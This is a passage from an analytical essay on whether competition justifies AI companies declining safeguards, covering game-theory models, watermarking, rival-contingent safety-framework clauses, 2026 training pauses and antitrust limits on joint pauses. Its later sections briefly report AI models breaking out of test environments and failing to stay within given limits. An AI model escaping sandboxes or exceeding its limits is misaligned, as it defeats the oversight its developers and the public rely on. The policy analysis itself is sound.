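Tort law also leaves some harms uncompensated for reasons unrelated to whether the company's conduct was acceptable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, however large the catastrophe. Neither problem changes the company's duty not to expose people to avoidable risk.

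Losing a lawsuit doesn't prove moral wrongdoing either. Under the EU directive, a maker may have to pay even if it took all reasonable care, because it can spread the cost of an injury more easily than the victim can bear it. Robert Utter, one of the judges in *Helling*, agreed that the eye doctors should compensate Helling, but he would have held them liable without fault, because a finding of negligence seemed to put moral blame on doctors who had taken all the precautions their profession usually prescribed. In his view, custom could excuse the doctors without depriving Helling of compensation.

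Utter's view is attractive for an individual doctor, who can't test every professional convention and has good reason to trust most of them. It is less attractive for a frontier developer. A company with hundreds of researchers can examine a custom before following it, and the largest companies do much to create those customs. A small firm that builds an app on someone else's model is more like the doctor, and it may well be excused if it follows the industry's usual advice and someone is hurt.

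Law can also add to what a developer owes. Hurwitz and Lu mention that drivers will settle on a side of the road even without a law. Neither side is better, but once other drivers rely on the convention, it is wrong to ignore it. A shared procedure for reporting dangerous incidents works similarly, because a regulator can compare reports and warn other companies only if developers send them in. Publishing a framework has a similar effect. If the company in the opening case tells the public that it screens for weapons requests, customers and regulators may stop asking for other protection. That gives the company a further reason to keep the filter on, even if the law never required it to make the promise.

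## Whether competition justifies or excuses declining a safeguard

A company that can't rely on its industry's customs may still argue that competition keeps it from being more careful than its rivals. It might agree that every developer should use a safeguard but refuse to go first, arguing that its customers would leave for a competitor without one. The strength of this argument depends partly on how its rivals would respond, which two simple games help to explain.

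### Two games with different advice

Suppose firms A and B must each decide whether to use a filter. Leaving it out saves money and attracts users who dislike refusals. But if neither firm has a filter, accidents drive customers away from both. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B uses the filter | B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the filter | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
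| A leaves it out | 10, 3 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B uses the filter, A earns 10 by leaving it out and only 8 by using it. If B leaves it out, A earns 6 by doing the same and only 3 by using it. A therefore earns more without the filter whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both leave it out and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had used it.

Now suppose the safeguard is a hidden mark in AI-generated text. Schools will pay for a detector that recognises both firms' text, but have little use for one that recognises only one firm's. If one firm marks its text and the other refuses to, schools will avoid the firm that refuses.

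| | B marks its text | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A marks its text | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
| A doesn't | 8, 3 | 6, 6 |

This is an assurance game, in which each firm does best by doing what the other does. If A thinks B will mark its text with probability q, A's expected payoff is 10q + 3(1 − q) from marking and 8q + 6(1 − q) from not marking, so A does better by marking if q is above 0.6.

The moral advice differs between the two games. In the assurance game, each firm has a selfish reason to adopt the safeguard once it trusts the other, so a hesitant firm can help most by creating that trust. It could announce a date for adopting the safeguard, let outsiders check its work, or go first if it can survive the temporary loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains by leaving the filter out even if it is certain that B will use one, so the firms need something that changes the payoffs, such as a law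 or a binding agreement. If B does use the filter, A can't claim self-defence for leaving its own out, because it is taking advantage of B's care.

Both tables also omit the people the products might hurt, so they show which choice is more profitable for A but not whether A may make it. Suppose that each model without a filter causes an expected $8 million of harm to outsiders every year. If B leaves its filter out, A loses $3 million by using one. Under Hand's formula, A should still use it, provided that the filter prevents the harm and doesn't just send dangerous users to B.

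### A race with many teams

Real developers have more than one rival, and they can vary how careful they are rather than just use a safeguard or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

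A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the two effects balance:

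se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Adding teams makes each team less careful, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know more. For e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
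|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. However, if each team knows only its own capability and winning depends heavily on skill, adding teams can make the race safer, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took those risks.

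The dangerous knowledge in the model is about rivals' capability, so this isn't an argument for keeping safeguards secret, which would make assurance harder. The teams in the model can already work out how careful their rivals will be, but real developers can't. A developer could therefore publish its safeguards to reassure its rivals without revealing how close it is to winning, although some test results would reveal both its safeguards and its progress.

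The model describes what teams would do if they cared only about their own results. It counts a disaster as a loss to the teams but leaves out the losses to everyone else, so it can't show that any of the teams' choices is acceptable.

### OpenAI's text watermark

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT but had not released it. According to TechSpot, the system slightly changes how ChatGPT selects words, creating an invisible pattern that a detector can find. The tool had been ready for about a year, according to The Decoder (2024). OpenAI confirmed that it had developed a watermark and said it was still considering the method while researching alternatives.

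Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that OpenAI's internal documents put the watermark's effectiveness at 99.9% when ChatGPT had written enough new text. We can't tell from this figure alone how often the detector would wrongly flag human writing. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 human essays, a university that checked 50,000 of them would have about 50 innocent students to investigate.

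OpenAI ran two surveys in April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. The other was of ChatGPT users, and reports of its result vary. Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30% would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI introduced watermarks, while Digital Trends reports that 30% would switch to a different model. The *Wall Street Journal* reports more narrowly that these users would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. The survey therefore doesn't show how many people would leave if every chatbot used watermarks. OpenAI may have been in an assurance game, or in a prisoner's dilemma that a common rule could solve.

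OpenAI had other reasons to hesitate. The watermark survived simple paraphrasing, but a user could remove it by having another AI model reword the text, so it would catch careless students more often than determined propagandists. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. And 69% of its users thought detection would be unreliable and lead to false accusations. One such accusation came from a professor at Texas A&M, who wrongly failed an entire class for supposedly using ChatGPT.

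These objections would matter even if OpenAI had no competitors, so they aren't about competition. Some of them also support releasing the tool. Teachers were already buying other companies' detectors, many of which guess from a text's style, and an accurate watermark might have led to fewer false accusations. The loss of users is a competitive reason, but a weaker one than it seems. Some of the people who would leave want to pass off ChatGPT's work as their own, and a company has little claim to the profit from that. Others are honest users who fear false accusations, a concern OpenAI could address by publishing the detector's error rates and limiting how schools use it.

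Google, by contrast, began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in May 2024, using a system called SynthID that works in a similar way. Its researchers compared user ratings across about 20 million marked and unmarked answers and found no meaningful difference. This is good evidence that the mark didn't make answers worse, but it has little bearing on whether students would keep using the chatbot if their teachers could detect the mark.

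European law has since weakened the competitive argument. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art. The rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing, and an amendment gives systems already on the market a few extra months to comply. The Act doesn't require OpenAI's method. But once the rule covers every chatbot sold in Europe, users there can no longer avoid marks by switching to another commercial chatbot. They could still run an open-weight model themselves and turn its watermark off.

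### Whether the duty waits for assurance

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for not going first. He argued that a person who kept his promises and behaved modestly where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. He thought moral rules always oblige us to want everyone to follow them, but oblige us to act on them only when it is safe to do so. A developer could similarly say that it wants every company to use filters and will add its own once it has some assurance that the others will too.

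Hobbes also held that people must seek peace as long as they have any hope of it, and that someone who has enough security and still won't follow the rules is choosing war. A developer that cites Hobbes should therefore be trying to get the assurance it says it lacks from its rivals. It could offer to switch on its filter on the same day as they do, or support a law that binds them all. If it has done nothing like this, it is using the lack of assurance as a pretext.

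Another difference is who gets hurt. Hobbes releases me from restraint towards people who may attack me, but the victims of a weapon made with a chatbot's help never threatened the developer and would gain nothing by exploiting its restraint. Someone who fears a knife attack may be allowed to carry a knife, but not to endanger bystanders by swinging it around in a crowd.

Hobbes was also writing about people who could be killed and had no government to protect them. Developers have courts and contracts, and they mostly risk losing market share. Still, bankruptcy is the closest a company comes to death, and its employees lose their jobs. The argument is strongest when a safeguard would ruin the firm and would do little good until others adopted it too. Shared watermarks for AI-generated text might meet both conditions for a small developer, but a weapons filter that adds 1% to computing costs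 meets neither.

### What competition permits

The philosopher Joseph Heath treats business as an adversarial activity, like sport. A baker does nothing wrong in her trade by opening a shop across the street from a struggling rival and taking all his customers, though it would make her a poor friend. Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that competition pushes firms to make better and cheaper goods, so society lets them try to beat each other in ways that would be unkind elsewhere.

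The permission doesn't cover strategies that defeat this purpose. A factory that dumps waste in a river can undercut a cleaner rival, but its goods aren't any cheaper to produce, because people downstream bear part of the cost. By the same reasoning, a developer may win customers with a faster model or a lower price, but not by leaving out a filter and letting strangers bear the risk.

Under Heath's argument, developers have more freedom to decline a safeguard when it would protect only the people who choose to go without it. Suppose one chatbot reminds users every hour to take a break and another doesn't. An adult who finds the reminders irritating may reasonably prefer the second, and its developer may compete for her business. This holds only if she knows what she is giving up, since a company that hides a danger from its customers isn't offering them a better product.

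*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) distinguishes accidents that injure a firm's customers from accidents that injure other people. Customers can avoid products that hurt them, so the market adds to the pressure that liability puts on a firm. The market adds much less pressure when the victims are outsiders, particularly in a catastrophe. Trout also describes AI developers as in an "existential" race for market share, which leads them to neglect safety research.

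Trout proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer owned jointly by the leading companies. Such an insurer could ask all of them for the same safeguards, which would give each company the assurance it lacks that its rivals will adopt them too. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though it didn't fund the research. Trout acknowledges that an insurer could also make developers less careful if it undercharged for the risk.

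The hardest case for Heath's view is a market in which rivals are already cheating. A factory that refuses to dump its waste may close, and the river may end up just as dirty. One firm's restraint may therefore make no difference, but dumping is still unfair competition.

### Staying in front to prevent something worse

Some developers believe that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that it would be safer under their control than under a rival's. They conclude that they may drop any safeguard that would make them lose the lead.

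Suppose that developer C would cause a disaster with probability 2% if it won the race with a certain safeguard, and 5% if it won without it. C believes that its rival, R, would cause one with probability 10%. It also thinks that it has a 50% chance of winning if it keeps the safeguard and a 90% chance if it drops it. The overall risks are:

- Keep the safeguard: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.
- Drop the safeguard: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%.

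Dropping the safeguard therefore seems slightly safer for everyone. But if C had a 60% chance of winning with the safeguard, the first figure would fall to 5.2% and C should keep the safeguard. Nobody can estimate these chances so precisely, and C has an interest in believing that the world needs it to win.

The main objection is that firms that reason this way create the race they fear. Suppose R makes the same calculation about C, and the two are in fact equally careful. Both drop the safeguard to make the world safer, but the winner then causes a disaster with probability 5%, compared with 2% if both had kept it.

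The race model gives the same result, because believing that a rival's victory would be terrible is a form of enmity. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability and μ = 2, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. Talk of a race could itself increase enmity. According to an entry on AI races on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describing AI development as a winner-take-all contest is likely to hinder cooperation.

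The best reply is that a developer doesn't decide for everyone. If a reckless rival is already racing, the developer can't stop it by considering what would happen if all developers reasoned alike. A country facing invasion doesn't have to disarm just because the world would be better if every country did. I expect reasons like this can sometimes justify dropping a safeguard.

But the reply justifies declining a safeguard in far fewer cases than developers tend to want. Outsiders have to be able to check that R is reckless, so C's suspicion isn't enough. C should also have proposed that both firms keep the safeguard, and R should have refused. And the safeguard has to be expensive enough to decide who wins the race, which is very unlikely if it raises computing costs by only 1%.

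Philosophers who accept that people may do harm to prevent something worse usually require the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm done. C would be increasing the danger it creates itself to avoid a danger from R, and the total would fall only from 6% to 5.5%. The argument also gets weaker each time C uses it, because C's victory is preferable only if C is more careful than R, and each safeguard C drops reduces that difference.

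### Whether competition changes how people behave

These arguments assume that competition puts real pressure on people's conduct. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in Bonn in 2012 with 787 participants, using mice left over from animal research that the laboratory would otherwise have killed. Some participants chose individually between €10 and saving a mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Of those who chose individually, 45.9% took the money, while 72.2% of sellers in the two-person market were willing to accept €10 or less.

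Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), they suggested that traders find it easy to think that someone else will make the deal if they don't. Developers also use the excuse that someone else will go ahead if they don't.

Other economists doubted this conclusion. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, pointed out that 47.7% of the mice in the two-person market died, hardly more than the 45.9% in the individual version. Falk and Szech had calculated that only about 21% should have died if bargaining hadn't changed people's values, because both traders had to be willing to take €10. Breyer and Weimann answered that someone who wants €12 can still make a deal with someone who will take €8.

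Falk and Szech's market participants had bargained ten times, whereas the others had decided only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two factors. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. When they compared a single individual decision with ten rounds of bargaining, they found almost the same gap as Falk and Szech, with 41.2% of individuals and 74.5% of market participants willing to take the money. The gap vanished when everyone decided once (41.2% against 41.8%). When everyone decided ten times, it was 69.4% against 74.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repetition seems to explain most of the original result, partly because both studies counted the lowest price a person accepted in any round.

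In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested whether competition makes people behave less morally. To avoid relying on any one design, they invited research teams to submit experiments and ran 45 of the 95 they received. Each of the 18,123 participants took part in one experiment, with or without competition. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. If we picked one person from each condition at random, the one without competition would behave better about 52% of the time.

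The results also varied widely between designs. Four experiments gave strong evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one gave strong evidence of the opposite. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about three in ten designs.

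In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play companies in a two-player AI race. In each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing Safe or one and a half by choosing Unsafe, which also paid more. The player ahead at the end won a prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions.

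The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. One reason may be that a player could win with a few Unsafe choices. Even with the 90% maximum, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race created a risk of only 10%.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and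 not significant in another.

This experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. It also provides little evidence about morality, since an Unsafe choice endangered only the player's own winnings. AI models wouldn't be reliable substitutes for human participants in further experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models follow extreme policies in races of this kind, while humans vary more.

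The research therefore provides little evidence that competition overwhelms people's moral judgment. It may still do so when a whole company is at stake, which experiments with small payments can't test. But even a large effect would only make bad conduct easier to predict without excusing it, because victims of cheating would have just as much reason to complain if most people cheated under pressure.

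### What is justified and what is only excused

Competition can justify leaving out a safeguard that does very little until rivals adopt it too, as long as the developer is making a serious effort to get them to adopt it. For example, a small firm does nothing wrong if it offers to join a shared scheme for marking AI-generated text but waits for others before marking its own. Competition can also justify leaving out a protection that informed users don't want and nobody else needs. In rare cases, a developer might be justified in dropping a safeguard to keep a much more dangerous rival from winning, if it had evidence that would persuade outsiders.

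If a developer endangers outsiders by declining a safeguard that would have protected them, competition can at most excuse the decision. Suppose a start-up's rivals have no filter, and the start-up would go bankrupt if it paid for one that adds 23.7% to its computing costs. Its position is a little like that of Dudley, the grocer who fired a good employee because mobsters threatened to beat him. We might blame the founders less for going without the filter than we would blame a rich company that did the same.

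Even this excuse is limited. The founders could sell something less dangerous, whereas Dudley couldn't escape the mobsters. English law doesn't accept duress as a defence to murder, even when the defendant's own life is threatened, so the fear of losing a business can hardly excuse putting many people's lives at risk. The founders may also have created the pressure themselves, for instance by promising investors growth they could achieve only without the filter. And the excuse no longer applies once a filter that costs 1% is available. The company in the opening case already has such a filter, so competition neither justifies nor excuses leaving it out.

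The difference between a justification and an excuse affects what other people may do. If the start-up is only excused, a regulator may still stop it, and the people it harms are owed compensation. The founders also have good reason to welcome a law requiring all developers to use the filter, since it would remove the competitive threat that they say made them leave it out. If they lobby against that law, their explanation becomes hard to believe.

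## How AI companies tie their safeguards to what rivals do

Several AI companies have written clauses into their safety frameworks that make their own safeguards depend partly on what their rivals do. The clauses differ in how much a company has to establish before it relaxes its safeguards, and in whether it has to tell anyone.

### The clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out.

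The clause affects only the safeguards, not which models count as dangerous. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it would give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021, so a rival that offers the same help in 2026 doesn't change the rating.

It is unclear whether the clause will survive. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework with tougher safeguards, but it did not publish the new text at the time. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework's thresholds to the company's newest model. OpenAI also has a second framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. That framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further protection, with no exception for what rivals do. California requires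 developers to follow their published frameworks, so loosening one might not free OpenAI from the other. However, OpenAI largely decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let it lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

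The version that took effect in February 2026 went further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That promise may seldom apply, because the leading American companies are rarely far ahead of one another.

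Google DeepMind gave a different reason in the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some protections have much less social value unless the whole field applies them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether other organisations do the same. This argument is most plausible for protecting a model's parameters from theft, since thieves who can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere don't need Google's. It is less plausible for a filter on a hosted chatbot, which still stops people who wouldn't look for another model.

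Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect without an explicit clause about competitors. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model arguably does not uniquely enable it, so the rival's carelessness could change how Meta classifies its own model.

| Company | What lets it do less | Conditions | Disclosure |
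|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, stay more protective than the rival | Public acknowledgement |
| Anthropic (2024) | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards and creates a serious risk | Anthropic's own model must add little risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation |
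| Anthropic (2026) | It lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Its promise to delay applies only if it leads and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other organisations don't adopt similar protections | None attached to the statement | None specific to this case, though Google aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
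| Meta (2025) | A rival's model already enables the same attack (implied, not stated) | None specific to rivals | None specific to rivals |

### The case for the clauses

A rival's conduct can change how much harm a safeguard prevents. For example, a filter might cost $5 million a year and prevent $8 million of expected loss. If a rival releases an equally capable model without a filter, and 90% of that harm now happens through the rival's model, the filter prevents only $0.8 million of loss and costs more than six times its benefit. Under Hand's formula, the developer would no longer have to use the filter, but under the British test with a factor of 10, it still would.

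A rival's lack of safeguards weakens the case for a company's own safeguards only when the harm can move to the rival's product. A terrorist refused by one chatbot can try another. But if a model breaks out of a company's own test environment, the company can't say that this would have happened at a rival anyway. Sandboxing and internal monitoring therefore keep nearly all their value whatever other developers do, so a policy clause about rivals gives little reason to relax them.

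Defenders also argue that a careful company loses influence if it falls behind. It would have less money for safety research and less say when governments write rules, and its staff may leave for whoever is building the best models. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes a June 2026 Anthropic essay that makes a similar argument about pauses. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would change which company was in front but would not create the wider public deliberation that a pause is supposed to allow. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

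In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes another kind of influence that works against the clauses. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If he is right, a company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival gives up some of its power to improve that rival. Amodei has an interest in this account because it is also a justification for Anthropic's existence, and recruits may be telling him what he wants to hear.

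The best argument for an explicit clause may be honesty. A company that expects to relax its safeguards under pressure does better to say so and state its conditions than to make an absolute promise and break it quietly. OpenAI's clause has the advantage of requiring a public acknowledgement, so other companies and governments would learn that something had gone wrong and could respond.

### The case against them

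Each company decides for itself whether it qualifies for its exemption. OpenAI judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, although it may know little about how they work, and whether the extra risk is meaningful. The risk condition is easier to meet than it sounds because OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An adjustment that made an attack killing a hundred people more likely might therefore not count as increasing the risk of severe harm.

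Small increases also add up. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 5% after one careless release. Four other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.4 percentage points and considering that too little to matter. The risk is now 6.6%, nearly a third higher, and every company can say it kept to its own policy.

The clauses may also trigger one another. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a careless start-up, Google may count OpenAI as another organisation without similar protections and relax its own. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival prevents a complete collapse, but the other companies could still settle just above the level of the least careful one, and may drop further if that company does.

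A rival's open-weight release could make the exemption permanent, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. OpenAI announced the clause without mentioning any duty to restore the old safeguards later, and after such a release there might never be an obvious time to do so. Yet as the open-weight model became outdated, a filter on newer, more capable models would again block harmful assistance that people couldn't get elsewhere.

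A narrower clause would avoid some of these problems. It could cover only harms that move to a rival's product, require an outside body to confirm that they had moved, and expire unless the company renewed it with new evidence. But a company that had only lost customers to a less careful rival couldn't use it, and such companies complain the most about competition.

### What companies did in 2026

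Two leading developers held back in 2026 while at least one major rival kept releasing models. OpenAI held back mainly after discovering that its models could break out of test environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it paused work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until the work met stricter security controls. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

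In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

Some of this restraint took computing power as well as time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing. OpenAI required it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models and whenever the Astra model used tools. The increase is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's older filter added, and OpenAI accepted it without waiting for its competitors.

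Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. In November it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had caused this delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety and related work, on top of several dozen it had already moved. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving the next one, with an exemption for safety research.

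Google took a different course, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have judged its safeguards adequate, so the releases don't show that it was careless. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Opinion varied within both companies. The AI Daily Brief lists Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer among more than 1,100 signatories of a letter saying that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately.

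### How large the competitive penalty was

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", which the company did not quantify. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

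Felstead cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept going would increase this length by a factor of roughly 2^(1.4/4) ≈ 1.27 during Anthropic's six-week delay (about 1.4 months). A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. This rough calculation probably overstates the loss, because Anthropic continued small-scale research during the delay, which may help it train a better model.

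The pauses refute the strongest version of the competitive argument, that a leading company can't hold back at all unless its rivals do. Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pause, because OpenAI had little choice but to fix systems that had failed. The delay is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view in June that pausing alone achieves little, though six weeks is much easier to bear than an indefinite pause. If OpenAI can use 20% more computing for monitoring, it is hard to believe that a 1% filter would make a company of that size lose its place in the market.

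These events don't show how large the penalty was, though. We don't know how many customers OpenAI would have gained with GPT-6.1 Astra, and some losses might appear only a year later, when a rival uses its model to train the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding back around the same time, which reduced what each could lose to the other. Both are rich, and a small company with one product might not survive the same delay. Companies that couldn't afford to pause presumably didn't.

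The companies also had selfish reasons to be careful. Another break-in by an escaped model could have led to lawsuits and new laws, so a pause may have protected OpenAI's business as well as the public. A safeguard that protects only people outside the company does less for its business, so the events of 2026 are limited evidence about whether companies would pay for an expensive safeguard of that kind.

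### Why companies can't simply agree

If the penalty comes from holding back alone, companies could avoid it by agreeing to hold back together, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like one.

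The risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and pauses work on any that fail. It notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead considers three ways of arranging this:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little legal concern, because the companies haven't agreed on anything.
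- Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with each other. This is the riskiest, because they are promising one another to restrict supply.

Unfortunately, the features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement.

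A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers may advise against taking the risk.

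Antitrust law is a much more serious obstacle to pauses than to many safeguards. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to product standards, so an agreement that every chatbot should have a weapons filter would probably be far safer legally than an agreement to stop training. It would be safer still if companies published their methods and each decided separately to use them. Antitrust law therefore gives a company little reason to leave out its own filter, even though it is a reason not to sign a joint pause.

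Antitrust law can also stop companies from agreeing to hold back safeguards. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled by agreeing not to do so. AI companies could face a similar case if they privately agreed that none of them would be first to adopt an expensive safeguard. Their published clauses differ from such an agreement because each company adopted its own, but together the clauses could have some of the same effect.

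Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would judge safety agreements under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies, though it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

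### Proposals for common rules

In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei acknowledged the legal difficulty of coordination between companies, writing that some forms of it would need government support.

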